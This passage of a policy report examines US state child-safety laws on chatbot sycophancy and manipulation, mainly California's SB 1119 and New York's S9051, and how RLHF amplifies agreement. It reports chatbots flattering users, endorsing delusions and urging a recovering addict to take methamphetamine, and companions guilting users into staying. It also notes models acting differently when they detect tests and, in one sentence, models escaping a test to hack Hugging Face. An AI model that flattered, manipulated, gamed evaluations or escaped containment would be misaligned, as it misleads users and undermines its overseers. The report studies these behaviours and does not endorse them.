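# Child-Safety Law as a Route to General Rules Against Chatbot Sycophancy and Manipulation

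## What are sycophancy and manipulation in chatbots, and why did lawmakers take them up?

Since 2025, US states have passed laws on how chatbots may talk to minors. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that converse in ordinary language, using large language models that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some of the new laws forbid flattery, excessive agreement and emotional manipulation. AI developers try to train the same faults out of their models for users of every age, so a rule written for children might lead to a rule for everyone. Whether child-protection politics is a sound way to reach a general rule depends partly on what the faults are and where they come from.

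### Three faults in one reply

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs the user's judgement, for instance through guilt, false intimacy or pressure to keep talking.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to sell ice cream by post, that it will stay frozen for a week in a plain cardboard box, and that she is going to bed. The chatbot calls the plan one of the most brilliant it has ever seen, agrees about the box, and says it will be lonely if she leaves. The praise is flattery, and whether she deserves it is a matter of opinion. The remark about the box endorses a false belief that she could easily test. Both are sycophancy. The plea to stay is manipulation because it works through guilt. A chatbot could correct her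 about the box and still press her to stay, so a test or law aimed at one fault can easily miss another.

Agreement in itself is harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as "inappropriate agreement", in which the model goes along with what users believe, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected them, added a caveat or held its ground. If the woman had planned to pack her ice cream in enough dry ice, "yes" might have been the right answer. A regulator therefore cannot just count how often a chatbot agrees, because somebody has to judge whether the user was right.

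Companion chatbots can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, which makes emotional pressure a particular worry. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users of the companion app Replika who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. It also describes companions that said they were hurt or afraid at the prospect. One cause the paper proposes is training for engagement, meaning how much people use the product. The makers of the chatbot XiaoIce explicitly trained it this way. The paper offers these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

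### How training on approval teaches agreement

A developer first trains a model on text and then on examples of good answers. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks, and it can then score any answer without human input.

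Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how a taste for agreement passes through this machinery. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training on those scores then changes how likely the model is to give each answer. In the idealised case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the training favours higher-scoring answers.

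As an invented example, suppose raters reading answers to a user with a false belief prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 62 times in 100. The reward model learns to score the agreeing answer about 0.5 higher. If the model agreed with such users 30% of the time before this stage, training with β = 1 raises that to about 41%, and β = 3 raises it to about 66%. The raters had only a mild preference for agreement, but training amplified it, and none of them wanted a model that endorses falsehoods two times in three.

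In general, under weak training pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones on prompts that contain a false belief. Under strong pressure, the average matters less because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate. A model that almost never agrees with falsehoods before this training will barely change. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

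*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters can favour agreement. It found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, and that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The newer Meta study, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, complicates this. It graded three sets of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

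These averages combine groups of raters with different preferences. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries built to capture diverse values, favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. So whether human approval teaches a chatbot to flatter depends on who gives the approval and what the developer asks them to judge, and a developer can change both.

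Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of agreement that involve no human rater. Developers increasingly use AI judges to score answers, and instructions that reward a pleasant-sounding value can end up rewarding deference too. For example, an AI-written scoring guide for "supportiveness" penalised answers that challenged the user's position. Training a small model on guides that emphasised such values, instead of their opposites, raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models, and chatbots with a memory feature routinely do something similar. None of these mechanisms depends on the user's age.

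### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind affected everyone who used ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released an update to that model, GPT-4o, on April 24 and 25, 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was soon praising virtually any idea uncritically, and that users complained it supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

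OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests failed to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data were positive. A company that judges a chatbot by whether people like it will have trouble detecting that it is too eager to please them, and may have little commercial reason to look. This is perhaps the best argument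 for an outside rule, and it applies to adults as much as to children.

Models have improved since then, although published test results lag behind new releases. On questions written to tempt a model into agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded inappropriate agreement in 0.18% to 47.88% of answers, depending on the model, with some Claude models close to zero. Models agreed inappropriately more often with users who signalled little openness to disagreement (34.2% on average) than with users who welcomed it (14.0%). The newest models in that study, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have all since had successors.

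*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested chatbots through the ordinary chat window, which researchers seldom do, as well as through the programming interface. Across its 56 conversations of 20 turns each, ChatGPT-5 in the chat window was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but substantial bad behaviour remained. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in its Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over the previous version, with a slight rise in "wet blanket" replies that discourage or moralise. Developers can evidently overcorrect when they reduce sycophancy, and a law could cause the same problem.

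Scores from late 2026 also need some care because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The report gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

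### From a general fault to a child-safety issue

Developers had treated sycophancy as a fault for all users well before legislators took it up. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Anthropic describes it as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful, and reports its efforts to reduce it as part of its work on general user wellbeing. An adviser who never disagrees is of little use to a doctor, a programmer or a teenager. Sycophancy also raises concerns about developers' control over their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the April update was worrying because OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. A company that cannot reliably stop its model from flattering people may also struggle to correct subtler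 faults.

Deaths changed the politics of chatbot sycophancy and manipulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill for a California legislative hearing on July 1, 2026, lists cases in which families or authorities allege that a chatbot contributed to suicide or violence. The cases include those of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, who died in Colorado in November 2023 after months of conversations with chatbots on the platform Character.AI, and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California, whose case, with that of Sewell Setzer III, became central to the lawsuits against chatbot companies. Peralta's family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her isolation. The list also includes a 23-year-old in Texas, but the issue got its name mostly from the teenagers' cases, which gave legislators identifiable victims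 in a way that faults in a chatbot's tone had not.

A letter from December 2025 shows the issue halfway through this change. The attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 42 states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They argued that such outputs are dark patterns, a consumer-law term for designs that have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The dangers they listed (validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive action, reinforcing negative emotions) follow OpenAI's own description of the GPT-4o update almost word for word, and that update was not specifically about children.

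The attorneys general's letter also included a page of reports from parents. One was about chatbots that claimed to be real people and told children they felt abandoned, to get the children to spend more time with them. The letter asked companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before release and to recall products if they could not stem it. Neither request depended on the user's age. The late June 2026 version of SB 1119 was narrower, requiring measures to stop "excessively sycophantic" responses to child users.

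### The legal vocabulary

The duties in these laws fall on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs, and sustain a relationship across several conversations, however it is marketed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can qualify. This breadth matters because a law limited to apps like Replika would not cover the most widely used chatbots.

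A rule for minors also requires someone to know which users are minors. Age assurance is any method of finding this out, such as an ID check, an estimate based on behaviour, or a signal from the user's device. Some of SB 243's duties, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives a company some reason not to ask users their age. A company that cannot tell minors from adults might apply the children's rules to everyone. Spillover occurs when a rule for minors in one place changes what adults or people elsewhere receive.

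Enforcement can come from public officials or private lawsuits. Under the June version of SB 1119, the attorney general and other public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue without waiting for an official, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 would also have let minors who suffer actual harm sue, or their parents on their behalf, but not an adult whom a chatbot had flattered into a ruinous investment.

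### What would make the route a sound one

People who call child-safety law a promising route to general rules may mean any of three things. The first is that legislatures will pass it when they would reject or stall a broader bill. The second is that it targets the right conduct, so an operator has to reduce sycophancy and manipulation and cannot comply just by showing a pop-up reminder. The third is that it also reaches adults, whether through spillover, later amendment or imitation elsewhere.

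A law can succeed on one of these counts without succeeding on the others. SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for users of every age, but that duty does not cover flattery. The June text of SB 1119 explicitly banned excessive sycophancy, but the ban protected only children.

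## Do child-safety chatbot bills pass more easily than other AI bills?

California's Senate Bill (SB) 1119 is the best evidence that child-safety chatbot bills pass more easily than other AI bills. The state Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

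The Senate's unanimous 39–0 vote took place on May 19, according to LegiScan's log of the bill's progress, *CA SB1119* (2026). Legislators amended the bill three more times before the Assembly voted on August 31, so the two chambers voted on different texts. Opposition stayed small throughout, with no committee in either chamber casting more than two votes against the bill. One of its nine sponsors was a Republican.

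### Twelve states and many dead bills

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Excluding laws from 2025, its list of enacted bills covers eleven states: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Newsom signed SB 1119 after the list was compiled, making California the twelfth. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also gives a total of twelve, for the first half of the year, but it names only eleven states, including California, whose SB 243 dates from 2025.

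Twelve states passed laws out of 98 bills, roughly one success for every eight attempts, which does not suggest that these bills pass easily. The ratio somewhat understates their success, because legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers and need only one version to pass. Washington's HB 2225 became law while a near-identical Senate bill lapsed. But other proposals failed entirely, including two bills in Oklahoma and one in Maryland that passed one chamber and went no further. New York's 2026 provisions passed as part of the state budget, which legislators had many other reasons to approve.

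The laws are more notable for their support from both parties than for their number. Republicans were the lead sponsors in Georgia and Nebraska, and Democrats in Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Rhode Island and Washington. Republican-led Idaho and Iowa also passed laws. However, passing a chatbot law is much easier than passing a rule on sycophancy. Of the enacted laws that Gluck and Fryc list, they mark only Washington's as dealing with sycophancy.

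### Bills about catastrophic risk

Child-safety chatbot bills can be compared with frontier-risk bills, which address severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. California's legislature passed one such bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a narrower bill that requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them.

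New York then enacted its RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. These are the three states covered in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on frontier laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three had Democratic governors. By contrast, fifteen states enacted chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026, although some of these laws do little more than require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human.

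Part of this difference comes from the small number of companies that build frontier models, not from popularity. A law in one large state can reach most of these companies, so other states have less reason to copy it. The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly describes the three states' laws as essentially a national framework in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

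The Illinois vote is also evidence against the idea that only child-safety bills pass almost unanimously. MeriTalk reported that SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. In the Senate, 91% of those who voted supported it, compared with 94% for SB 1119 in the California Assembly. The bill had substance, since it was the first to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. But it applies to very few companies, because it covers only developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and use an enormous amount of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

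Governors have been a harder test than legislatures, and there the child-safety bills have no visible advantage:

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Frontier risk | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Frontier risk | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Frontier risk | Became law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Frontier risk | Passed 110–0 and 52–5; Governor JB Pritzker signed it |
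| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Chatbots, with extra duties towards minors | Newsom signed it |
| AB 1064 (California, 2025) | Chatbots for minors | Newsom vetoed it |
| HB 2311 (Arizona, 2026) | Companion chatbots | Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it |
| SB 1119 (California, 2026) | Chatbots for minors | Passed 39–0 and 64–4; Newsom signed it |

The table shows that a child-safety bill can fail in the same year that a bill on catastrophic risk becomes law. But eight prominent bills are too few to estimate a bill's odds of becoming law, and the table omits the chatbot laws that governors in other states signed without controversy.

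### What the vetoes have in common with the successes

Newsom's decisions in autumn 2025 are the most useful comparison because the governor, legislature and season were the same. By October 13, he had signed SB 53 and SB 243 (California Governor's Office, 2025). He vetoed AB 1064, even though it had the most emotive campaign behind it. Adam Raine's parents were among those who urged him to sign it (Wolffe, *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*, Sacramento Bee).

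AB 1064 was also the stricter of the two chatbot bills. The privacy group EPIC judged its limits more substantial than SB 243's, and Newsom objected that it might keep minors off chatbots altogether. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* notes that lobbyists for OpenAI and other large technology interests opposed the bill. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored it, blamed them for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

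A named victim and grieving parents were not enough to win in 2025, but the same parents won a year later. By then, the demand had changed from keeping risky chatbots away from minors to making operators manage the risk, and the largest operator had changed sides. It is hard to say which change mattered more.

Arizona's HB 2311 is a lesser reason for caution. Its lead sponsor was a Republican and Governor Hobbs is a Democrat, so a bill on an issue with support in both parties can still fail if the legislature and the governor disagree.

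### Who supported SB 1119

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in July that supporters of SB 1119 included the Los Angeles school district, the California Catholic Conference, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the AI policy group Encode. Few AI bills bring together a school district, a church and a group worried about advanced AI. Each had its own reason to back the bill, without needing to take a view on how dangerous frontier models are. Senator Padilla said the law would help avoid a repeat of "the social media disaster", which had already angered constituents of legislators in both parties.

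The opponents were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. They asked for amendments more than they argued against protecting children, which would have been unpopular. They called the ban on excessive sycophancy subjective and proposed a list of specific forbidden conduct instead. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill treated a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork like an app built for companionship. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected on First Amendment grounds. The state's accountants also wanted changes, because they considered the audits to be accountants' work.

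Civil-liberties groups are often the most effective critics of child-safety laws, but they did not unite in opposition here. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, a bill in the same package that restricts "addictive" social media features for under-16s, arguing that it would amount to a full ban. Lecher said the chatbot bill had broader support. Rules about how a product behaves seem to divide these groups less than rules about who may use it.

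This coalition won provisions that bills on other subjects lacked, including families' right to sue. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), every other bill it reviewed from that session left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. As TechNet reminded the committee, legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 243 in 2025 after industry objected. A year later, they put one into SB 1119 over the same objections. The second child-safety law was stronger than the first, which is the pattern supporters of this route hope for.

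### The ballot measure that never reached the ballot

The bargaining over SB 1119 began with a threat to bypass the legislature. After the AB 1064 veto, Common Sense Media prepared a ballot initiative, a proposal that becomes law if voters approve it, and OpenAI prepared a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law while Common Sense Media's contained new bans, and that under both texts the initiative with more "yes" votes would win. That rule can help the milder proposal, because voters who want to protect children may well approve both. If the milder one gets slightly more votes, the stricter one fails, and its opponents never have to campaign against child safety.

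OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance, prohibit advertising targeted at children, give parents more control, and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. OpenAI therefore publicly backed a rule to protect minors from one form of manipulation about three months after Newsom vetoed the bill that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed.

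Other advocates distrusted the deal. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode, EPIC and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee and leave the matter to lawmakers. According to Decrypt, their main complaints were that the measure defined harm too narrowly, limited enforcement and restricted families' ability to bring claims. Children Now, an advocacy group, later told the Assembly committee that the measure had "numerous loopholes".

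A critic quoted by LAist also pointed out that, once voters had approved the measure, any change would need two thirds of the legislature. This is probably the most serious flaw for anyone who hopes a children's rule will later grow into a general one, because the first version would have been close to final.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the ballot initiative on hold. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill adopted its framework of age assurance, risk assessments and audits, and the committee noted that both supporters and opponents preferred the ordinary legislative process. The initiative probably helped SB 1119, because a company facing a public vote on children's safety has a strong reason to negotiate. However, nobody involved has said that this pressure was decisive.

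### What OpenAI's support is worth

In 2025 OpenAI argued against state AI laws in general. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, wrote favourably about a federal moratorium on them, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed such laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the company was helping to shape SB 1119, in talks that a source said "occasionally got heightened". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

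OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on August 28 to support the bill "strongly", the same day legislators made their last amendments. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, says that the amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to Newsom the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and no public evidence ties Altman to the changes.

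The bill that the companies endorsed appears to have been narrowed but not gutted, judging by the June text and the summary of the final version from Padilla's office. The June text required an operator to notify a parent whose account was linked to the child's if there was a substantial risk of any "covered harm", which included financial harm and severe emotional harm. The final version requires notice only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the operator knows that self-harm has happened. The June text also let a harmed child sue over any violation, while the final version limits suits to violations of certain duties, such as crisis referrals, default settings and the prohibitions on harmful outputs.

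But those prohibitions still cover excessive praise or flattery and emotional manipulation that fosters reliance, so the right to sue still applies to the conduct this report is about. The audits also survived. Adam Raine's parents, who had campaigned for the stricter bill the year before, endorsed the result. The companies seem to have won changes to secondary provisions while most of the main ones stayed intact.

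OpenAI had other reasons to be pleased. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, ten days before the letter, and its rules for users under 18 already prohibited romantic engagement and encouraging emotional dependence. A law costs a company little if the company already does much of what it requires, but it may cost smaller rivals a lot. The American Innovators Network had complained that audits and annual risk assessments would burden startups disproportionately.

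The letter lists seven requirements that OpenAI supports, including determining a user's age and limiting targeted advertising. The list does not mention flattery or the right to sue. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, repeated the list three days later and added that study during implementation "can help improve key provisions". Companies that lose an argument in the legislature often try again when officials write the regulations, and the attorney general has not yet written the audit rules.

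Forlini reports that Anthropic, by contrast, negotiated an exemption from the law's duties because it does not allow users under 18. That is reasonable for a children's law but a problem for anyone who wants a general one, because the law then doesn't require a company that excludes minors to make its chatbot less sycophantic for anyone.

Company support is a poor guide to a bill's quality, which has to be judged from the text. OpenAI endorsed a law that lets families sue it, but Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* describes the company also backing a bill that would have shielded it and other developers from some claims.

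### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between child-safety chatbot bills and frontier bills had narrowed by the summer of 2026, at least in the states that take up frontier bills at all. The Illinois vote is one sign of this. Another is that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI made the request after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legislators could now point to an incident involving frontier risk, as they had been able to do for chatbot bills since the first lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. But on September 30, AI executives met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, as WilmerHale noted.

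The November 2026 midterm elections and that autumn's calls to slow frontier AI came too late to affect any of these votes. Their effect on state bills should start to show in the 2027 sessions.

Frontier-risk bills are an imperfect comparison for a rule on sycophancy. They require a few developers to prepare for disasters, whereas a general ban on flattery would govern what chatbots tell adults every day and would face objections about free speech and paternalism that frontier bills mostly avoid. A better comparison would be the same ban with and without an age limit. California came close to providing one when Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, asked for SB 1119 to cover all users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the request in one sentence but did not recommend it to the bill's author, although it did recommend several other requests. The law that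 Newsom signed protects minors. Lighter duties that cover all users have fared better. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island all require chatbots to remind users of every age, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

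## How do California and New York word their bans on flattery and validation?

A child-safety law can make chatbots more honest with children or only less gushing, depending on its wording. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse (2026) cites Justine Gluck, co-author of the Future of Privacy Forum's bill tracker, who says California and New York now have the most comprehensive chatbot laws for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The conduct rules in California's SB 1119 take effect six months later. Both laws restrict flattery of minors, but neither makes factual accuracy part of the test, although an earlier California bill did.

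### AB 1064 and validation over accuracy

AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have stopped operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (Tosney, 2025), the Assembly's analysis of the final bill, lists six kinds of such behaviour. Most were obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. The list also included excessive sycophancy, which meant putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of "factual accuracy or the child's safety".

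Because of the word "or", a chatbot could fail this test by endorsing a harmless falsehood, or by endorsing a dangerous choice without saying anything false. Tosney cites a research test in which a chatbot urged Pedro, a taxi driver recovering from addiction, to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Another example is GPT-4o telling a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. Pedro was an adult, and the GPT-4o update reached users of every age, so the case for protecting children from validation rested partly on what chatbots had told adults.

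Opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that nobody could apply the accuracy test. They wrote that it is impossible to determine what is accurate on many topics, and that some answers to children should take the child's beliefs into account, such as when a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real. They also asked whether a chatbot should "coldly" tell a child that a sick parent will die. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* summarized the complaint as being that the bill, by requiring factually accurate answers, would have made companies and regulators the arbiters of fact.

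The Santa example is a good one because a chatbot that says Santa is real puts a child's belief ahead of the truth, and few parents would want the state to punish it for that. The sick parent is a weaker example because the clause did not require a chatbot to be blunt, or even to answer. The chatbot could gently say that it does not know and suggest talking to a relative or the doctor.

The version Axios reported also overstates the clause, which prohibited ranking validation above accuracy. A chatbot that got a date wrong would not have broken it just by making that mistake. Still, an official would usually need to know the right answer before accusing a chatbot of sacrificing accuracy. The right answer is easy to establish for the date of a battle but hard for the causes of a war.

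The clause was probably most troublesome when combined with the "foreseeably capable" test, under which even a rare lapse could make a chatbot unlawful for minors. Even the best model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested sometimes agreed inappropriately. On a strict reading, an operator could comply only by excluding minors.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He added that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and to check its output for bias and misinformation. He called the interactions that the bill addressed "abhorrent" and promised to work on a new bill.

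The message does not mention sycophancy, validation or flattery, or adopt the argument about arbiters of fact. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, did not specifically defend the clause either. She told Axios that the bill targeted the most harmful characteristics of chatbots, "including erotica and addictive engagement", and would still have allowed educational tools. Newsom had therefore left room for a rule about accuracy that did not drive minors off chatbots altogether, but the next bill did not include one.

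### SB 1119 before the summer amendments

The June 25, 2026 version of SB 1119 defined sycophancy differently. A response was "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Such a response was "excessively sycophantic" if it was likely to have "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Operators had to take measures to prevent excessively sycophantic responses to children.

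The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the second definition to the California Consumer Privacy Act, which uses almost the same words to define a dark pattern. That wording fits the argument the attorneys general made in December 2025 that sycophantic outputs are dark patterns. But a typical dark pattern is a fixed design that an investigator can screenshot, such as a cancel button hidden at the bottom of a page. A chatbot writes each reply afresh, so an investigator would have to show how its replies were likely to affect a child's decisions.

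The new definitions left out beliefs as well as accuracy. AB 1064 covered validation of a user's beliefs, preferences and desires, while SB 1119 covered only preferences and desires. Read literally, SB 1119 did not treat agreement with a child's false belief as sycophantic unless the child also wanted the belief to be true.

The concern shifted from accuracy to engagement. As evidence, the committee cited a Stanford study in which people came to trust sycophantic chatbots more and wanted to use them more. However, a model can become sycophantic because raters like agreement, even if its developers aren't trying to keep anyone talking. An operator could have argued that engagement was neither the main purpose nor the main effect.

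Industry groups criticized the wording. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and wanted a list of forbidden conduct instead. The American Innovators Network said the ban was too vague to comply with and would invite censorship. The committee suggested that Senator Padilla clarify the definition.

The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, defended the bill's aim more than its wording. It described a teenager who tells a chatbot that they feel worthless and want to disappear. The group argued that training a model on positive feedback rewards it for validating and deepening that feeling when it should point the teenager to crisis support. It called sycophancy "a curated design choice". OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that carelessness can be just as important, but a developer that chooses its reward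 signals can still change them.

Other supporters wanted stronger language. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego asked for elements of New York's bill, and CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on simulating emotional intimacy, affection or friendship. The committee suggested aligning the two states' bills. Critics and supporters thus both wanted a list of forbidden behaviour, but they disagreed about what it should include.

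### What California enacted

The next amendment to SB 1119 deleted both definitions and the ban on excessively sycophantic responses (CalMatters, 2026). Legislators replaced them with several narrower prohibitions, including one on "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". That wording survived the final amendments in August and is now law.

The enacted section requires operators that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour. Besides flattery, the list includes:

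- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

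These rules cover much of what people mean by manipulation. A chatbot that tells a child "I'll be lonely if you log off" would fall under at least two of them. The rules are also much easier to apply than a test of whether a reply impaired someone's decision-making.

The final amendments widened the ban on encouraging "continued reliance" for emotional support to cover any such reliance, and added "capable of emotion" to the claims a chatbot may not make. But they deleted a ban on expressing emotional attachment to a child.

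They also deleted the previous amendment's general duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". This was close to a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Under it, a prosecutor could have argued that a chatbot's tendency to agree with dangerous beliefs was an unreasonable risk, even if the chatbot never flattered anyone. Operators must still assess the risk of such harms and reasonably mitigate any risk they identify.

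An operator that has taken reasonable measures does not violate the law just because its chatbot gives one overly flattering reply. An earlier version counted every prohibited output as a separate violation, but the enacted one does not. A child who sues must show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Few teenagers will suffer that from excessive praise, so enforcement of the flattery rule will depend mostly on public prosecutors and on the independent audits, which existing chatbots do not need until January 2029. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032.

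### How New York's ban became broader

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9051 on January 27, 2026. Its first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". According to the California committee's analysis, New York's bill built on AB 1064's language. If so, its drafters kept the comparison with safety but dropped the comparison with accuracy.

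The flattery clause was one item in a list of ways a chatbot might simulate companionship. The list also banned chatbots from using "I", "my" or "me" to describe themselves and from framing outputs as personal opinions.

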